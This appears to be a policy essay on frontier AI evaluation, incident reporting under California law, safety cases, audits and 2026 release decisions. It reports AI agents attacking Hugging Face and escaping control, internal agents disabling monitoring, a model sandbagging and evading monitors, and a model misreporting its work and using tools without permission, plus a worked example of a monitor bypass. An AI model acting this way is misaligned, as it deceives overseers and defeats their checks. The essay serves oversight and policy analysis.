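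Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must produce an annual anonymised summary starting on 1 January 2027, so there are no official figures yet. A summary that lists no incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the reporting law's definition of an incident apparently left out even the July attack.

Snow also told the committee that what the state knew about the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosure. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' own accounts would probably be more useful than anything the state received under SB 53. The companies deserve credit for their openness this time, but SB 53 adds little if the state still depends on them to volunteer information.

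Several people and organizations want to change California's AI law. Guru suggested reconsidering its computing threshold, since one of the models in Anthropic's incidents wasn't a frontier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked for stricter rules. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

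### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under older, more general laws than SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. He also seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law.

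Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

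These remain allegations. METR's report supports the claim that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but it does not assess whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI's statements about May and June show that it had seen related behaviour before the attack. A court would have to decide whether that behaviour made an attack on another company foreseeable, and whether OpenAI did too little about it.

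Other officials' statements need the same care. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, one member of a coalition of states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. But OpenAI told METR that the model was for research and not intended for production.

The most important allegation for incident reporting in Bonta's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. The figures may be less damning than they sound, because "lost control" could cover anything from a blocked attempt to a successful break-in, and OpenAI may have disclosed the worst cases. But those details came out through an investigation that included a subpoena, and no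 reporting scheme had required OpenAI to provide them.

The lawsuit might also make companies more reluctant to disclose near misses. OpenAI itself announced the attack, invited outsiders in and published a long report, and four months later the state sued. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safest to write less down. Aviation's rules would have protected early reports of the message boards, giving OpenAI a reason to report them in May. Those rules would not have protected the attack, so the attorney general could still have sued over the harm.

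Boone reports another event that may test California's definition sooner. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened in internal use, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception seems not to apply. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on whether the agents used deception and how much catastrophic risk their behaviour revealed. OpenAI is the first to decide both points.

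## Turning test results into a release decision

Before release, a developer may have a capability score, a red team's log, a penetration test report, stress test results and a list of incidents. Each supports a different claim under different conditions, so the developer can't simply add them up. A safety case combines them into one argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

Formal safety cases began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among their current uses. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, so a developer that writes one for launch and never updates it defeats much of its purpose.

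*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope defines which system and which use the case covers, and the objectives set the required level of safety. The argument breaks a top-level claim into supporting claims until each is narrow enough for a test to provide evidence for or against it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at an invented company, RobotCorp. It also records warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which could undo a claim. RobotCorp's managers only have to decide whether to fund more work. The case is therefore an argument that the company could justify deployment later, once it has built certain controls and gathered the evidence, and it does not support approving deployment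 now.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model called Heron, whose only safeguard is a monitor that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company's main safety claim is that, for six months after release, Heron won't enable criminals who have no expert hackers to shut down a hospital's network. The company would need separate safety cases for misuse by states and for biological weapons.

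| Practice | Result | Supporting claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | With the monitor off, Heron took over a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 runs | Heron has the ability, so the case must rely on the monitor and on security | The simulation resembles a real hospital |
| Red-teaming | Experts needed 120 hours to find a universal jailbreak | These criminals won't find one | Nobody publishes or sells a working jailbreak |
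| Stress test | At ten times normal traffic, the monitor blocked 980 of 1,000 planted attacks | The monitor still works when the service is busy | The planted attacks resemble real ones |
| Penetration test | Starting from an employee's account, testers failed to remove a planted file in 12 weeks | These criminals can't steal the weights | The criminals are no more skilled than the testers |
| Incident reporting | In a four-month trial, the monitor raised three alerts, and staff closed each account within an hour | The company notices misuse and stops it | The monitor catches most misuse |

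The red-team result, the stress test and the incident record also depend on every request passing through the monitor, an assumption the table leaves out. Suppose that a month after release an engineer adds a feature for resuming long tasks, and resumed tasks skip the monitor. The 120 hours, the 98% and the quick account closures no longer apply to anyone who uses the feature. The weights are still secure, but a criminal can use the feature to get unmonitored access to a model that took over the network in 30% of runs. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

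The incident record would look better, because the monitor raises the alerts and requests that bypass it would raise none. Repeating the original tests on the old routes wouldn't reveal the problem either. A program could reveal it with much less work by sending a harmless marked request through every route into the product each day and confirming that the monitor recorded it. The company could also list "a request bypasses the monitor" as a defeater, so that anyone adding a feature knows that a bypass reopens the case.

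### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes regulation that would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold an item that would alert attackers to a new threat. They would have to halt development if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

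For an existing model, they list three assumptions: evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation was adequate. A proxy task is valid only if a model that fails it can't do the dangerous task either. This is a demanding condition, because even if Heron had failed on the simulated network, the company would still have had to rule out other routes, such as persuading a hospital employee to reveal a password. Forecasts about later models need seven more assumptions, one of which is that evaluators are tracking everything that improves ability, including changes in architecture and data.

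Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for some misuse risks, but see no current way to justify several of them for autonomous models. Applied strictly, their proposal would therefore stop much frontier development now, although they present it as a practical way to increase transparency. A legislature could require developers to publish their assumptions without requiring them to halt development when they can't justify them. This would take developers little effort and would give outside experts specific assumptions to challenge.

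### Reading an evaluation report

Most readers have no safety case to examine and must judge evaluation reports one at a time. The first five questions below largely follow OpenAI's guidance for evaluators. The answers come from METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Item | What to find out | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the evaluators conclude, and whether the test could support it | The model wouldn't fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement |
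| Version | Which model and safeguards they tested, and whether customers get the same | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards |
| Access | What they could see beyond the model's answers | Raw written reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's harness and answers to a questionnaire |
| Budget | Days, tokens, attempts and cost | No figures in the summary |
| Validity checks | How many runs cheating or refusals spoiled, and how this changed the score | Estimates from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating |
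| Redactions | What the evaluators left out, and whether it affects the conclusions | A confidentiality agreement applied; METR says the developer's review didn't change its conclusions or tone |
| Veto | Who could have stopped publication | OpenAI, for conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information |
| Changes since | New versions, corrections and incidents | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July |

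METR openly states most of the report's weaknesses. The main claim relies on scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

In its report, METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. But when agents running partly on that model later attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face stopped them before OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own tests. The report's conclusion about the model's ability still holds, but its secondary conclusion about monitoring is now much weaker.

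METR had also warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks later, breaks fewer rules in tests and can evade some of OpenAI's monitors when told to.

Publication terms vary even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication but didn't ask for their approval. It left out some supporting details without marking every omission. It also offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without an announcement. If so, readers can't tell whether a company left because it disliked the findings.

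On 22 September, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) revised some health scores in the system card because of a misconfigured test, and noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations. Such corrections are easy to miss, so anyone quoting the card should give the date of the version they read.

### What an audit adds

An auditor can check things that outside testers often have to take on trust, such as whether the company released the version the evaluators tested and whether the person who approved the release had seen the results. In the Heron example, an auditor comparing the company's software changes with its approval records might have noticed that nobody had reviewed the new feature.

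A company can pass a compliance audit even if its safety framework is weak. For example, if a framework promises only to "consider" cyber results before release, a company can comply by briefly considering alarming results and then releasing the model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Under the Illinois Act, auditors will also recommend improvements where appropriate, according to the law firm Cooley.

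Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Work | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of one system | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
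| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
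| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought companies could achieve only AAL-1 immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

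METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks closest to AAL-1, because METR tested one model and relied partly on the company's answers. Illinois doesn't specify a level. Its auditors may see the sort of records an AAL-2 auditor would, but unlike an AAL-2 auditor, they don't have to repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since AAL-3 auditors could conclude with great confidence that it isn't.

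Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the model in use is the one they tested. If the Heron audit had included such conditions, its finding would have lapsed the day the new feature launched.

### Thresholds and who may stop a release

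A developer should fix its thresholds before seeing the results, because a team with a launch date can nearly always find a reason why a bad score doesn't count. The wording also matters, because a threshold that applies when a company can't rule out a danger takes effect much earlier than one that requires proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), its framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

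Companies can also abandon a threshold. In February, Anthropic loosened its pledge to hold back development. According to Axios, the company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. That may be true, but a company could use the same argument against almost any precaution that would slow it down.

A safety case should name the person who can stop the release, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He has suggested that Congress empower a federal body to decide when a pause is warranted.

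The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the present voluntary federal scheme because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision.

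Evaluators cannot stop a release, and a developer can refuse them access. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

### Updates and internal use

A developer needs to revisit its release decision whenever it changes the model, its safeguards or its tools, or opens the model to a new group of customers. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and added new automated attacks.

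A decision made at public release comes too late for models that staff already use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release test would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a new alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

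METR (2026) considers periodic reviews of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment than a review of one model at its public release. Anthropic has begun publishing risk reports that it expects to update every three to six months, in addition to the system cards that accompany new models. Periodic reports still need a trigger for earlier updates in urgent cases, because a model can do a lot of work inside the company in three months.

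### Releases in 2026

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. It still published a 244-page system card, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, so people without access could read about the model's risks.

OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June while the US government sought early access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*.

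OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a workable test when nobody knows what absolute level of these behaviours is safe, but a model can pass while keeping its predecessor's faults.

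On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for a more capable model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that the company limited its own staff's use of a frontier model and might extend the delay in January. Anthropic has given embedded evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models.

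Other bad results didn't stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could verify its final safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September knowing that the model could sandbag undetected when told to, and that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credits OpenAI with disclosing this, but describes the release as "shipping a behaviour it has not solved".

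OpenAI replies that these findings came largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks fewer safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. The added monitoring is a real precaution, but it doesn't fully address the evidence that Astra can sometimes evade monitors.

### The burden of proof

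Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, thinks evaluation does more harm than good. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour argues that because leading experts warn AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to prove that their research won't cause it, and stop if they can't. Alfour says external evaluation reverses this burden of proof by letting companies continue unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. The companies also control the outsider's access, timing and confidentiality terms. Alfour adds that people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the situation isn't urgent.

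Alfour knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted before release. The delays of 2026 do little to weaken this claim, because they seem to have followed developers' own tests or government requests. The closest counterexample is GPT-5.6. AISI broke its safeguards and OpenAI repaired them, but the release went ahead.

Several readers replied that evaluators had helped pass existing laws, and that a legislature can more easily require testing when competent testers already exist. One cited American drug regulation, which has required drug makers to prove both safety and efficacy before selling a drug only since 1962, under a rule that built on earlier, weaker ones. The same reader notes that the stronger rule also took a public outcry over a disaster, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

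Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations are somewhat informative if readers understand what the evaluators tested, and that the usual alternative is to rely on "vibes" or industry self-regulation. An article from Torchbearer Community, a group Alfour co-founded, repeats the criticism but acknowledges that much public knowledge about scheming and biological risks exists because evaluators got access and published. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that evidence and a working verification system can help policymakers make better decisions.

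Alfour is right that a warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In the EU, the Commission can now restrict or withdraw a model, so the claim that no law requires action is out of date there, though it still largely describes the United States. But testing doesn't by itself put the burden of proof on outsiders. A regulator could require a safety case before release and treat a missing or unconvincing one as a reason to refuse. The developer would then have to make the case for release, and evaluators' results would be evidence for judging it.

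The complaint that external evaluations give unearned reassurance is harder to answer. Evaluators' evidence is better than a developer's word only if readers also learn the limits of that evidence, and METR put its warning about OpenAI's right to block conclusions in a footnote, where readers may miss it.
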